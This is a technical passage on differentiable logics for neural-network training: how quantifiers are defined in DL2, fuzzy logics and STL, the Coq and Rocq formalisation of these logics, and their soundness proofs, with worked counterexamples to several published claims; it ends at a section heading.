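The paper does not work through the integral for a simple case, but this is easy to do. Let X be uniform on the interval from 0 to 1, so that p is 1 there and 0 elsewhere, and take the formula ∀ (x : Real) . 1 ≤ x. In DL2 its body has the value x − 1 on this interval. The lowest value is −1, at x = 0, so the formula should evaluate as clearly false.

Only the part of the ball from 0 to γ has nonzero probability. The integral of x − 1 over it is γ²/2 − γ, which is −0.095 for γ = 0.1 and about −0.01 for γ = 0.01. As γ goes to 0, the integral goes to 0, which means "true" in DL2.

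The same happens whenever g is bounded near x_min. If g stays between −M and M there, the absolute value of the integral is at most M times the probability of the ball. A random variable with a density takes any single value with probability zero, so this bound goes to zero as the ball shrinks. Read literally, the definition therefore gives 0 to every infinitely quantified formula with a bounded body, whether it begins with "for every" or "there is". The value 0 means true in DL2, completely false in the fuzzy logics, and borderline in STL.

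### Dividing by the probability of the ball

An average over a region needs a division by the region's probability, and the printed formula lacks it. With the division, the expression becomes a conditional expectation, the average of g(X) given that X lies in the ball:

lim (γ → 0) [ ∫ over B(γ) of p(x) · g(x) dx ] / [ ∫ over B(γ) of p(x) dx ].

In the test case this is (γ²/2 − γ)/γ = γ/2 − 1, which tends to the correct minimum, −1, as γ → 0. The limit is also correct whenever g is continuous at x_min and every ball around x_min has positive probability, because on a small enough ball g is arbitrarily close to g(x_min), and so is any weighted average of its values there.

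So the repaired definition mostly returns the plain minimum, which Ślusarz and colleagues rejected. The density cancels out, and the distribution affects the result only by determining which regions have nonzero probability.

The repaired definition differs from the minimum where g jumps. DL2 gives x ≠ 0.5 the value −ξ at x = 0.5 and 0 everywhere else. The formula "for every x, x ≠ 0.5" is false, and the minimum of these values is −ξ. But the average over any ball around 0.5 is 0, because a single point does not affect the average, so the repaired definition makes the formula true.

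Robustness itself can fall into this gap, because DL2 turns the premise into strict comparisons, which contain ≠. Take the one-input example with ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.2, where the formula is

d < −0.1 ∨ 0.1 < d ∨ (the output moves by at most 0.2).

Let ξ be 1, and suppose the output moves by 0.5 at d = 0.1 and never by more. At d = 0.1 the three parts have the values −0.2, −1 and −0.3, and "or" gives −0.06. Strictly inside the ε-region the value never drops below −0.003, and outside it the value is 0. The minimum is therefore at an isolated point on the edge, and the averages around it tend to 0, so the network gets the value "true" even though it breaks the requirement. The plain minimum avoids this mistake by giving −0.06.

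### Whether there is a minimum

Both the printed and the repaired definitions require x_min to exist. The *Quantifiers* page of Vehicle's documentation has an example requiring a network's first output to be positive for any 10-by-10 input. If that output is the sum of the 100 entries, it has no lowest value, and neither does the DL2 or STL value of the formula.

Replacing the minimum by the infimum, the greatest lower bound, gives every formula a value, but a false "there is" statement can then get the value "true". Consider a network with one input x and the output 1/(1 + e^(−x)), which is always above 0 and approaches 0 as x falls. "There is an x with output at most 0" is false, but its value in DL2 is the least upper bound of the negated outputs, which is 0, or "true".

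A continuous function on a closed and bounded region always has a lowest and a highest value. Limiting the inputs to images with pixel values from 0 to 1 would therefore guarantee that these values exist for formulas without jumps. But the quantifier then covers only that region. If X is uniform on the interval from 0 to 1 and the minimum is taken over that interval, "for every real x, 0 ≤ x" comes out true.

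The choice of X matters especially for robustness, where X follows the distribution that the training data is drawn from. An image with adversarial noise added may have zero probability under that distribution, in which case a quantifier limited to likely images would skip the inputs that the requirement is about. A uniform distribution over the ε-region would include them, but Q assigns x its distribution before x̂ and ε are supplied.

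### The 2023 soundness proofs

The Logic of Differentiable Logics (2023) has theorems claiming that DL2, Gödel logic and product logic are sound, with quantifiers included. Soundness here means that if a formula's value is the logic's "true", then the formula is provable in LJ, a standard calculus for intuitionistic logic.

On the literal reading, all three theorems fail. DL2 gives "for every x, 1 ≤ x" the value 0, which means true in DL2, although the formula is false. The fuzzy logics give the true formula "for every x, x == x" the value 0, which means false in those logics. Its negation then gets 1 − 0 = 1, or completely true, which is a counterexample to soundness.

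The proofs do not use the integral. Their step for "for every" is that if the minimum is the top value, the body must have the top value at every input. This is right for a minimum, and elsewhere the paper says it defines quantifiers "as global minima and maxima", so the intended definition is evidently the minimum. The revised version, which introduced the hyperbolic tangent into the comparison rule, still prints the integral without the division. The Coq work by Affeldt and colleagues leaves out quantifiers, so it neither corrects the definition nor depends on it.

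Even with a true minimum, the next step of the proof has a gap. It goes from the body being true at every input to LJ proving the body with x left as a variable. For example, "for every x, 0 ≤ x × x" has DL2 value 0, and LJ can prove each instance because the paper gives it an oracle that compares any two given real numbers. But a proof for all x at once needs the general fact that squares are not negative, and the oracle doesn't supply facts about variables.

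### Which logics let "for every" commute with "and"

In ordinary logic, "for every x, A and B" is equivalent to "for every x, A, and for every x, B". Ślusarz and colleagues ask whether the two sides have the same value in each differentiable logic. They call this property quantifier commutativity and say the literature had not discussed it. They find it only in Gödel logic, where "for every" and "and" are both minima and the order of taking minima does not matter.

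The formula (x ≤ 0) ∧ (1 ≤ x) shows the difference. The values below are for x between 0 and 1. Here "for every" means the minimum, and the fuzzy logics use the hyperbolic-tangent rule for comparisons.

| Logic | For every x, (x ≤ 0 and 1 ≤ x) | (For every x, x ≤ 0) and (for every x, 1 ≤ x) |
|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 0.238 | 0.238 |
| Łukasiewicz | 0.076 | 0 |
| Yager, p = 2 | 0.238 | 0 |
| Product | 0.238 | 0.057 |
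| DL2 | −1 | −2 |
| STL, ν = 1 | −0.83 | −1 |

In the last column, the two halves of the formula have different worst inputs, x = 1 for the first and x = 0 for the second, but the logic adds or multiplies the two penalties as if both occurred at the same input. A user who splits one requirement into two and searches for a counterexample to each will therefore train on a different loss than if the requirement were kept whole.

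The table also confirms that the authors don't apply their definition as printed. Under the printed integral, every entry would be 0 and all six logics would commute.

A finite "for every", by contrast, commutes with "and" in every logic except STL, because "and" is associative and commutative in those logics and the conjuncts can be regrouped. In DL2, for instance, adding two terms at each position and summing the results gives the same total as summing each term separately. LDL's finite and infinite "for every" thus obey different laws. Ślusarz and colleagues list the search for infinite quantifiers that commute with the connectives as future work.

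They also left the search for minima to later work. Their training experiments used random sampling instead, so the results do not test any reading of the definition.

### Means in place of minima

A different line of work starts from averages. Capucci (2024), in *On Quantifiers for Quantitative Reasoning*, uses truth values from 0 to ∞, where 0 is false, ∞ is true and "not a" is 1/a. A logarithm links this scale to losses, so that a loss ℓ corresponds to the truth value e^(−ℓ), and a loss of 0 to the value 1. The quantifiers are p-means. For a body f, a probability distribution P over the inputs and a positive number p, they are

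∃ᵖ f = (∫ f^p dP)^(1/p) and ∀ᵖ f = (∫ f^(−p) dP)^(−1/p).

With p = 1, "there is" is the ordinary average and "for every" is the harmonic mean. If f is 1 on half of the inputs and 4 on the other half, the average is 2.5 and the harmonic mean is 1.6. With p = 10, "there is" gives about 3.73 and "for every" about 1.07. As p grows, they approach 4 and 1, the highest and lowest values of f.

At p = ∞ the definition uses the essential supremum and essential infimum, which ignore events of probability zero. The essential infimum always exists, though it may be 0, so there is no need to assume an x_min. It also handles the robustness example above correctly, because it ignores the isolated point on the edge and detects the violations inside. However, "for every" now means "for almost every", so "for every x, x ≠ 0.5" counts as true.

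The formula 1 ≤ x, which broke the 2023 definition, has loss 1 − x, so its truth value on Capucci's scale is e^(x−1). Converted back to the DL2 scale, ∀ᵖ gives −0.54 for p = 1, −0.77 for p = 10 and −0.95 for p = 100, and tends to −1. All are negative, as they should be. Every input also contributes to the result, and thus to the gradient, while the gradient of a minimum depends only on the worst input.

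For finite p, however, good inputs can outweigh bad ones. Suppose that values of 1 or more count as true, a threshold Capucci allows. If f is 1/2 on a tenth of the inputs and 4 on the rest, ∀¹ is about 2.35, so the formula counts as true. With p = 10 the value falls to 0.63, so the formula counts as false, but it would still count as true if f were 1/2 on only one input in 2,000. Adversarial examples are often that rare. Logics like DL2 avoid this problem because their values never rise above "true", so good inputs cannot offset a violation.

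The p-mean also lets us read softmax, which turns a list of scores into probabilities, as a logical sentence. In this system "A implies B" has the value B/A. When p = 1, the sentence "for every s, φ(s) implies φ(x)" therefore has the value f(x) divided by the average of f, which is softmax up to a constant factor. At p = ∞ its value is f(x) divided by the maximum of f, which is 1 exactly when x maximizes f. Capucci's work began as an attempt to explain this connection.

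### The formalisation in Coq and Rocq

*Quantifiers for Quantitative Logics in Coq*, by Marulanda-Giraldo, Komendantskaya and colleagues, describes a project to formalise p-means on top of the Coq work by Affeldt and colleagues. Their motivation is that Gödel logic, with infimum and supremum as quantifiers, is the only fuzzy logic among those they consider whose extension to quantifiers is both sound and complete, but they rule it out for training because its connectives are not continuous. The Gödel implication used in the algebraic literature is indeed discontinuous, but minimum and maximum are continuous. Their drawback is that they pass the gradient to only one argument.

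The project description includes Coq definitions of the p-mean, the geometric mean (the case p = 0), and the essential supremum and infimum. The essential supremum of f is the greatest lower bound of the numbers that f exceeds only with probability zero. The project requires Hölder's inequality, a standard bound on the integral of a product, for functions that can take infinite values. MathComp's version didn't cover such functions, and while extending it the team found a bug in an encoding of the power function.

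The proofs of ten properties of the p-mean were still in progress. One property is that "for every x, P" equals "not (there is an x such that not P)". Others move an implication into or out of a quantifier, or state that the p-mean rises with p. A user needs these laws to rewrite a formula without changing its loss.

One property, that the p-mean over a subset A of the inputs is never higher than the p-mean over all of them for any p from −∞ to ∞, cannot hold as written. The inequality is plausible for "there is", since a smaller set has fewer candidates, but it should be reversed for "for every". If f is 4 on A and 1 elsewhere, and both sets have positive probability, the essential infimum is 4 on A and 1 on the whole set. A proof attempt in Coq would expose this error, because the case of negative p could not be completed.

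Soundness and completeness were planned as later work. In *Quantifiers for Differentiable Logics in Rocq*, an extended abstract presented at a verification symposium in July 2025, Marulanda-Giraldo, Komendantskaya and colleagues (2026) still "seek to" give quantifiers rigorous semantics, verify their properties and prove the resulting logics sound and complete.

### Quantifiers that fit the connectives

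Capucci (2024) gave no proof system, and tried and failed to derive the quantifiers from a general categorical theory of quantification. In the talk *A Second Taste of Quantitative Logic*, Capucci (2025) sketched a new construction intended as the semantics of a logic with quantifiers.

*Adequate Losses via Quantitative Linear Logic* (Capucci, Atkey and colleagues, 2026) gives a proof system for formulas without quantifiers. One of its conjunctions is the harmonic p-sum, (a^(−p) + b^(−p))^(−1/p), which approaches the minimum as p grows. This conjunction commutes with the p-mean quantifier ∀ᵖ when both use the same p, because raising to the power −p turns the conjunction into a sum and the quantifier into an integral, and the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals.

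For example, let p be 1, and let A have the values 1 and 4 on two equally likely inputs and B the values 4 and 1. The conjunction is 0.8 on both inputs, so "for every x, A and B" is 0.8. "For every x, A" and "for every x, B" are each 1.6, and their conjunction is also 0.8. This is the kind of quantifier that Ślusarz and colleagues were looking for, and it does not require the minimum. It works only with the matching conjunction. If "and" is multiplication, "for every x, A and B" is 4, but the conjunction of the two separate statements is 2.56.

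Capucci and colleagues also prove that the loss of a specification in their logic measures exactly how far the specification is provable. They call this quantitative adequacy and contrast it with the DL2 theorem about a loss of exactly 0, which training never reaches in practice. Their theorem covers only propositional specifications, so it does not yet apply to a robustness formula that quantifies over all images.

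## How the logics are encoded in Coq and Rocq

Before Coq can check a theorem about every formula, it needs definitions of a formula and of the value each logic assigns to it. Affeldt and colleagues wrote these definitions in 2024 for a core of LDL without quantifiers, and revised the encoding for the 2026 Rocq version.

### Formulas as data

A Coq user can define an inductive type by listing the ways to build its members, called constructors. The standard example is the natural numbers, whose constructors are zero and successor. Zero is a natural number, the successor of a natural number is a natural number, and there are no others. The number 2 is the successor of the successor of zero, and a program can take it apart one constructor at a time.

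Formulas can be built in the same way. One constructor turns a number into an expression, another joins two expressions into a comparison, and another joins formulas with "and". The formula (6 ≤ 5) ∧ (7 ≤ 5) becomes a tree with "and" at the top, two comparisons below it and four numbers at the bottom.

Affeldt and colleagues use intrinsic typing, defining LDL expressions as a family of Coq types, one for each type of LDL. `expr Real_T` contains the expressions for real numbers, `expr (Vector_T 784)` those for vectors of length 784, and so on. Each constructor fixes the types of the expressions it accepts and produces, so a user cannot write an ill-typed expression, such as a comparison between a vector and a truth value. A single Coq type for all expressions would allow such comparisons. The usual way to rule them out on paper is a separate set of typing rules, as in the 2023 version of LDL,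 but every theorem then needs the extra assumption that the expression is well typed.

The constructor for looking up an entry of a vector shows how it works:

`ldl_lookup : forall n, expr (Vector_T n) -> expr (Index_T n) -> expr Real_T`

For every natural number n, `ldl_lookup` takes an expression for a vector of length n and an expression for a position in a vector of the same length, and builds an expression for a real number. Sharing n rules out the lookup `v ! 784` in a vector of 784 entries. Positions have the MathComp type `'I_n`, whose members are the natural numbers smaller than n, so using 784 as a position in this vector would require a proof that 784 is smaller than 784.

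Comparisons have this constructor:

`ldl_cmp : forall x, comparison -> expr Real_T -> expr Real_T -> expr (Bool_T x)`

The comparison constructor takes a comparison symbol (≤ or =) and two real-number expressions, and builds a formula. The x is a marker for negation, explained below. Coq rejects (6 ≤ 5) ≤ 1 with a type error because 6 ≤ 5 is a formula, and the constructor requires a real expression there.

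The encoding represents a network with a constructor that accepts any mathematical function from lists of n reals to lists of m reals. It does not model layers, weights or floating-point numbers. The theorems therefore hold for every network, but their proofs cannot use any fact about how a network computes its output.

### From one flag to four

DL2 has no negation, so a common syntax must somehow keep ¬ out of DL2 formulas. The 2024 encoding attaches a flag to the Boolean type, with the possible values `def` and `undef`, and gives negation the type

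`ldl_not : expr Bool_T_def -> expr Bool_T_def`.

Negation takes only formulas with the flag `def` and produces a formula with the same flag. Comparisons can have either flag, which is why `ldl_cmp` has an x. The constructors for "and" and "or" require all their parts to have the same flag, and the result has that flag too. A formula that contains ¬ anywhere must therefore have the flag `def`.

This also makes the flag useful for stating theorems. A theorem about all members of `expr Bool_T_undef` is a theorem about negation-free formulas. Affeldt and colleagues use the flag this way for DL2 and also for STL, which has a negation that breaks their soundness theorem.

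By 2026 the authors needed finer control, because they had added an implication and split the conjunctions into two kinds. Besides ∧ and ∨, now the lattice operations (normally minimum and maximum), the syntax has ⊙, which in DL2 is the sum, and a matching "or", ⊕. Affeldt and colleagues now attach four flags to the Boolean type. The definition for DL2 reads

`boolT_dl2 := boolT neg_undef impl_def m_def l_undef`,

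which means no negation, an implication, ⊙ and ⊕ available (the `m` stands for "monoid", the algebraic name for a structure like that of ⊙), and no lattice operations. The paper prints three such sets:

| Logic | ¬ | ⇒ | ⊙ and ⊕ | ∧ and ∨ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The four fuzzy logics | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| DL2 | no | yes | yes | no |
| STL | yes | no | no | yes |

Two entries are odd. STL's weighted conjunction is listed as a lattice operation, although it cannot be one because it is not associative. DL2 has no ∧ or ∨ here, although the same paper defines them for DL2 as minimum and maximum, and both are needed to prove that DL2 forms a residuated lattice. These entries do not invalidate the proofs, because a lemma need not use the ready-made set. For example, the lemma that ⊙ is associative in DL2 fixes only the flag for ⊙ and leaves two others open.

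### What the core language leaves out

The 2024 version dropped lam, let and the quantifiers. The stated reason was to have a simpler core for studying soundness, the algebraic laws of the connectives, and differentiability. The grammar also has no variables, addition or multiplication, and it includes only two of the six comparisons.

Most of these omissions matter little, because Coq itself has functions and definitions. The helper *bounded* from the 2023 robustness formula, which needed lam and let, can be an ordinary Coq function that builds a formula. Arithmetic can be added through the constructor for functions, which is how Affeldt and colleagues define vector subtraction and the L∞ norm. "For every position i" can be expressed as a conjunction of 784 formulas.

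The encoding leaves out the quantifier "for every image x". Coq's own "for every" produces a statement that is true or false, but training needs a number. The x in the encoded robustness formula is therefore fixed from outside, and the formula's value describes the network only at that input. As in DL2, the worst x must be found outside the language.

Implication was also missing in 2024, so the worked example covered only the conclusion of robustness, that the output moves by at most δ. The 2026 version restores ⇒ and can express "if x is within ε of x̂, then the output is within δ" as one formula. It also adds functions with two arguments, such as vector subtraction, because real properties often involve them. The definition of the robustness formula uses only comparisons and ⇒, so it leaves the other three flags open, and any logic with an implication can interpret it, which excludes STL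 in its ordinary form.

The restored implication is a new one for DL2. If the premise has value a and the conclusion has value b, the implication has value −max(a − b, 0). In the earlier one-input example (ε = 0.1, δ = 0.2, output moved by 0.5), this gives −max(0 + 0.3, 0) = −0.3, which is the full size of the violation. Rewriting the implication as "not P or S" gave −0.00225.

The new formula can count a true implication as false when the input is outside the ε-region. For example, if the input moves by 0.15, which is outside the region, and the output again moves by 0.5, the implication is true because robustness only constrains inputs inside the region. But the premise has the value −0.05 and the conclusion −0.3, so the formula gets −0.25, which counts as false in DL2. The old rewriting correctly gave 0. Anyone who trains on the new formula should therefore keep the search inside the ε-region,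 as DL2's projection step already does.

### One interpretation function per logic

A function translates each LDL type into a Coq type. `Real_T` becomes the real numbers, a vector type becomes lists of the right length, and the Boolean type also becomes the real numbers in every logic. Each logic then has an interpretation function that maps an expression of type t to a member of the translation of t.

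These functions recurse on the tree. For (6 ≤ 5) ∧ (7 ≤ 5), the DL2 function reaches "and", calls itself on the two comparisons, gets −1 and −2, and adds them. The STL function works the same way, but its formulas for a negative and a positive lowest value are separate definitions, so that lemmas can be proved about each alone. Another function interprets every formula as true or false, and the soundness theorems compare the logics with it.

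Coq accepts a definition only if every case returns a value of the promised type. Accepting the interpretation function therefore checks much of the 2023 type soundness theorem without a separate proof. The exception is the truth domain. Every logic's truth values have the type of real numbers, so type checking does not ensure that a fuzzy value lies between 0 and 1. Affeldt and colleagues had to prove this separately, and doing so exposed the faulty comparison rule of 2023.

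The 2024 proof that "and" is associative in DL2 takes one line. It unfolds the interpretation, which turns both sides into sums, and cites the library's lemma that addition of real numbers is associative. Proving the same property for Yager logic takes about 100 lines because its "and" contains powers and roots.

DL2 and STL also have a second interpretation over the extended reals, the real numbers with −∞ and +∞ added. This lets "true" and "false" be the top and bottom of the truth domain, whereas the version over ordinary reals needs finite substitutes. Proofs are harder over the extended reals because MathComp-Analysis has fewer lemmas about them and the procedures that solve inequalities automatically do not apply. The proof calculus of STL∞, the limiting case of STL in which "and" is the minimum, required solving every set of inequalities by hand. It needs the infinities because ∞ is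 the only value that leaves every other value unchanged when combined with it by a minimum.

### Induction, and the move from lists to functions

Most theorems about all formulas use induction. One proves the claim for the simplest formulas, such as comparisons, and then shows for each connective that if the claim holds for the parts, it holds for the whole. Coq generates an induction principle for every inductive type, but this formalisation needed a hand-written one. The paper attributes this to its extensive use of dependent types, which are types that depend on values, such as `Vector_T 784`.

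STL's "and" takes any number of formulas at once, so its 2024 constructor takes a list of formulas, which made induction harder. Coq's automatically generated induction principle supplies no assumption about formulas inside a list. A custom principle has to add the assumption that the claim holds for every formula in the list, and each proof that uses this assumption must then show that the formula in question is in the list.

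In 2026 the constructor takes a number n and a function that assigns a formula to each position from 0 to n − 1. The induction hypothesis is then that the claim holds at every position, with no membership to check. Vectors also changed from lists of fixed length to functions on positions. Affeldt and colleagues report that the change preserved essentially the same expressive power, greatly simplified the induction principle and removed about 650 lines. It also lets the type of the function that computes STL's conjunction require n + 1 positions, so the function can never receive an empty list, which would have no minimum.

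### The size of the development

Affeldt and colleagues list the number of lines in each file for both versions. In 2026 the file `ldl.v` became `dl.v`.

| File | Contents | 2024 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mathcomp_extra.v` | lemmas on repeated minima, maxima and sums | 504 | 520 |
| `analysis_extra.v` | lemmas for real analysis and extended reals | 820 | 745 |
| `ldl.v`, later `dl.v` | syntax, interpretations, definition of shadow-lifting | 417 | 681 |
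| `dl2.v` | properties of DL2 | 259 | 325 |
| `fuzzy.v` | properties of the four fuzzy logics | 731 | 1,590 |
| `stl.v` | properties of STL | 977 | 1,206 |
| `dl2_ereal.v` | DL2 over the extended reals | 211 | 207 |
| `stl_ereal.v` | STL over the extended reals | 362 | 478 |
| `stl_infty.v` | STL∞ | – | 234 |
| `seq_calc.v` | proof calculi for Gödel, Łukasiewicz and product logic | – | 2,354 |
| `seq_calc_dl2.v` | proof calculus for DL2 | – | 532 |
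| `seq_calc_stli.v` | proof calculus for STL∞ | – | 491 |
| Total | | 4,281 | 9,372 |

The 2026 entries add up to 9,363, nine fewer than the printed total.

In 2024 the language and all its interpretations made up less than a tenth of the code. Nearly a third consisted of general lemmas that the libraries lacked, and STL took more lines than the four fuzzy logics combined. The growth since then comes mainly from the proof calculi, which account for 3,377 lines.

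The 2024 file `analysis_extra.v` contained L'Hôpital's rule, which the shadow-lifting proof for STL needs, and Cauchy's mean value theorem, on which the rule depends. L'Hôpital's rule has since moved into the public library MathComp-Analysis. The definition of partial derivatives, which the library also lacked, remained in the project's own files.

Ślusarz, Affeldt and Bruni (2024) published the code as *Formalisation of Differentiable Logics in Coq* under the permissive MIT licence. The repository, `formal_LDL`, dates from 21 April 2023, about six weeks before the conference at which Ślusarz and colleagues presented LDL and the paper proofs that the formalisation corrects. Software Heritage, a public archive of source code, keeps a snapshot of the 2024 version, and the 2026 paper cites the same repository with the date 2025. The README gives instructions for installing the code with the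 package manager OPAM or building it from source. Its download command spells the repository name with a hyphen instead of an underscore, so it may need correcting.

### Other machine-checked work

Atkey, Daggitt and Kokke had already formalised differentiable logics in Agda, a programming language and proof assistant, as part of a formal account of Vehicle, the language people would use to write specifications. Both projects formalise the meaning of formulas, but the Coq version proves more about how gradients behave. According to Affeldt and colleagues, the Agda work does not cover shadow-lifting, which requires large libraries for real analysis.

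In *Constrained Training of Neural Networks via Theorem Proving*, Chevallier, Whyte and Fleuriot (2022) encoded a single logic, a temporal logic over finite sequences, in the proof assistant Isabelle. They proved that its loss function is sound and differentiable, then had Isabelle generate a program from the definitions and connected it to PyTorch for training. Affeldt and colleagues compare seven logics but generate no training code, so a user still has to write the loss function by hand or rely on a compiler such as Vehicle's, which their proofs do not cover.

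Other projects formalise the networks themselves. Murphy, Gray and Stewart proved in Coq that the training procedure for a perceptron, a one-layer network, converges. Bagnall and Stewart used Coq to obtain guarantees on how well a trained network will do on new data. Desmartin and colleagues are building a certified checker for the proofs that neural network verifiers produce, which concerns verification, the other half of Vehicle's task.

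## Soundness: when does a "true" value mean the formula is true?

If a formula has the value 1 in Gödel logic or 0 in DL2, a user will conclude that the requirement holds. A logic is sound if that conclusion is always correct. With an unsound logic, training can reach the lowest possible loss while the network still violates the requirement.

### Provable in LJ, or true in Boolean logic

Earlier work on differentiable logics compared their values with ordinary Boolean truth. For formulas without quantifiers, Boolean truth is easy to compute by deciding each comparison and combining the results with the usual rules for "and", "or" and "not". Ślusarz and colleagues argue that this procedure cannot be used for formulas with quantifiers, so in 2023 they instead compared the values with provability in LJ, Gentzen's calculus for intuitionistic logic. Under this definition, a logic is sound if every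 formula with the value "true" is provable, and complete if every provable formula has the value "true".

In 2024, Affeldt and colleagues left out the quantifiers and returned to Boolean truth. They call a logic sound if every formula with the same value as the constant True is true in Boolean logic, and every formula with the same value as the constant False is false. A sound fuzzy logic therefore gives the value 1 only to true formulas and 0 only to false ones. The definition does not cover the values in between.

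LJ does not assume that every statement is either true or false, so it proves fewer formulas than are true in Boolean logic. Soundness against LJ is therefore generally a stronger requirement than soundness against Boolean logic. The two are equivalent for formulas without quantifiers, because Ślusarz and colleagues add an oracle to LJ that decides every comparison, and the rules for the connectives then prove or refute every combination of comparisons.

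The results of 2024 are as follows.

| Logic | Value that counts as true | Sound against Boolean truth | Formulas covered, or a counterexample |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gödel | 1 | yes | all formulas of the core language |
| Łukasiewicz | 1 | no | (3 ≤ 1) ∨ (3 ≤ 1) has value 1 |
| Yager, p = 2 | 1 | no | (3 ≤ 2) ∨ (3 ≤ 2) has value 1 |
| Product | 1 | yes | all formulas of the core language |
| DL2 | 0 | yes | formulas without ¬ |
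| STL | 0 or more | yes | formulas without ¬ |

### The proof for Gödel logic

Ślusarz and colleagues write ⊢ e if LJ derives e from no assumptions, and e ⊢ if assuming e leads to a contradiction. For Gödel logic they prove two claims together:

1. If e has the value 1, then ⊢ e.
2. If e has the value 0, then e ⊢.

The proof is by induction. It starts with comparisons and then treats each connective, assuming that both claims already hold for the parts.

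- **Comparisons.** If a comparison has the value 1, it holds, and the oracle lets LJ prove it. If it has the value 0, it fails, and LJ can replace it with ⊥, the constant for "false", which is contradictory.
- **Not.** If ¬e has the value 1, then e has the value 0, because the 2023 negation is 1 − a. Claim 2 gives e ⊢, and a rule of LJ turns this into ⊢ ¬e. This case is the reason for proving the two claims together.
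- **And.** If the smaller of two values is 1, both are 1, so LJ proves both parts and hence the conjunction. If the smaller value is 0, assuming that part is contradictory, and so is assuming the conjunction.
- **Implies.** If max(1 − a, b) is 1, then a is 0 or b is 1. Either the premise is contradictory or the conclusion is provable, and LJ derives the implication from either fact.

The printed proof omits the case for "or". In Gödel logic it is easy to prove, since the larger of two values can be 1 only if one of them is 1. This argument fails in Łukasiewicz and Yager logic.

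The Coq proof follows the same plan, with Boolean truth in place of derivations in LJ. It relies on inversion lemmas, which infer the values of a compound formula's parts from the value of the whole. For example, if min(a, b) = 1, then a = 1 and b = 1. This lemma holds only if no value can exceed 1. If 1.5 were allowed, min(1, 1.5) would be 1 although the second part is not 1. In product logic, 2 × 0.5 would be 1 although neither part is. For the soundness proofs, Affeldt and colleagues therefore had to show that fuzzy values stay between 0 and 1.

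Soundness also depends on the comparison rule. As shown earlier, the rule printed in 2024 makes −2 ≤ −5 completely true, which would refute soundness for all four fuzzy logics. Dividing by |x + y| instead of x + y fixes this, because the quotient is then positive whenever x is greater than y. Coq would not have accepted the Gödel theorem for the printed rule, so the definition in the code presumably differs. The examples below use positive numbers, for which the two versions agree.

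### True formulas with values below 1

Gödel logic is sound but not complete. Ślusarz and colleagues show this with the formula ¬(5 ≤ 3). In LJ, the arithmetic rule replaces 5 ≤ 3 with ⊥, so assuming 5 ≤ 3 leads to a contradiction, and the negation rule then gives ⊢ ¬(5 ≤ 3). But 5 ≤ 3 has the value 1 − 2/8 = 0.75 in Gödel logic, so the provable formula ¬(5 ≤ 3) has the value 0.25 instead of 1. Ślusarz and colleagues note that all the fuzzy logics have this problem.

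During training, a network that already meets a requirement can still incur a loss. Suppose the requirement is ¬(x ≤ 3) for some output x. When x is above 3, the requirement's value is (x − 3)/(x + 3), which is 0.25 at x = 5 and 0.9 at x = 57. The value never reaches 1, so the loss keeps pushing x upwards even though any x above 3 meets the requirement.

Implication has the same defect in the 2023 version. The formula (5 ≤ 3) ⇒ (5 ≤ 3) is true whatever 5 ≤ 3 means, but its value in Gödel logic is max(0.25, 0.75) = 0.75.

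Formulas that contain only ≤, =, "and" and "or" don't have this problem. A true comparison has the value 1 exactly, and the "and" and "or" of every fuzzy logic return 1 whenever Boolean logic would return "true". The problem therefore comes from applying "not" to a false comparison with a value above 0. DL2 avoids this step by pushing the negation into the comparison. The full LDL of 2023 has strict comparisons, so one can write 3 < 5 instead of ¬(5 ≤ 3), which raises the value from 0.25 to 1. The 2024 core has only ≤ and =, so it doesn't allow this rewriting.

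### Two false statements that add up to "true"

The comparison 3 ≤ 1 is false and has the value 1 − 2/4 = 0.5. Łukasiewicz logic interprets "or" as min(a + b, 1), so

(3 ≤ 1) ∨ (3 ≤ 1) has the value min(0.5 + 0.5, 1) = 1.

The logic gives its highest value to a formula that is false on both sides.

The same problem can occur when the two sides of the disjunction differ. Suppose a formula requires at least one of two outputs to be at most 1, and both outputs are 2. Each comparison has the value 2/3, and their sum is above 1, so the disjunction again has the value 1. The loss is at its minimum and its gradient is zero, so training does not correct the violation.

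The defect also affects the value 0, which stands for completely false. The formula ¬(3 ≤ 1) is true but has the value 0.5. Łukasiewicz "and" is max(a + b − 1, 0), so the conjunction of ¬(3 ≤ 1) with itself is true but has the value 0.

Ślusarz and colleagues trace the problem to the Łukasiewicz implication, min(1 − a + b, 1), which is 1 whenever the value of the premise is no higher than the value of the conclusion. An implication with the value 1 therefore doesn't determine the value of either part, so the induction cannot continue. For example, in ¬(3 ≤ 1) ⇒ (3 ≤ 1), both sides have the value 0.5, so the implication has the value 1, but its premise is true and its conclusion is false. In an appendix, they still call Łukasiewicz logic sound for formulas without negation or without implication. The "or" example contains neither, so this weaker claim is also false.

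A different comparison rule does not ensure soundness. Under the hyperbolic-tangent rule in the revised 2023 paper, 3 ≤ 1 has a value of about 0.04, but 3 ≤ 2.6 has the value 0.62, and joining copies of it with "or" gives 1, even though the formula is false.

Yager logic with p = 2 interprets "or" as min(√(a² + b²), 1), which can make a false formula count as true. The comparison 3 ≤ 2 has the value 1 − 1/5 = 0.8, so (3 ≤ 2) ∨ (3 ≤ 2) has the value min(√1.28, 1) = 1. The comparison 3 ≤ 1 has the value 0.5. Joining two copies of it with "or" gives only √0.5 ≈ 0.71, but joining four gives √(4 × 0.25) = 1.

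In general, the disjunction of n copies of a formula with value a has value 1 whenever n · a^p is at least 1, so no finite exponent p makes Yager logic sound. A larger p only makes the failure rarer. With p = 10, the disjunction of two copies reaches 1 only if each has a value of at least about 0.93.

### Why product logic and DL2 escape

Product logic interprets "or" as a + b − a · b, which equals 1 − (1 − a)(1 − b), so it is 1 only if a or b is 1. For example, 3 ≤ 1 has the value 0.5, and joining n copies of it with "or" gives 1 − 0.5ⁿ, which is below 1 for every n. Product logic interprets "and" as a · b. Since a and b are between 0 and 1, this product is 1 only if both are 1, and 0 only if one of them is 0. The 2023 implication, 1 − a + a · b, is 1 only if a(1 − b) = 0, so either the premise has the value 0 or the conclusion has the value 1.

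The soundness of DL2 depends on similar facts. Its truth values are never positive, so a sum is 0 only if both terms are 0, and a product is 0 only if at least one factor is 0. The converses also hold, so a DL2 formula built from ≤, =, "and" and "or" has the value 0 exactly when it is true. Ślusarz and colleagues did not discuss completeness for DL2 because their result covers only some of the connectives.

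All these proofs are about exact real numbers, so the soundness theorems for product logic and DL2 do not rule out rounding errors in a training program. In standard 64-bit arithmetic, the product-logic "or" of 54 copies of the false formula 3 ≤ 1 rounds to exactly 1, and a finite "there is" over 784 pixels has many more disjuncts than that. In DL2, a product of many small violations can round to 0.

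### Infinite truth values in STL

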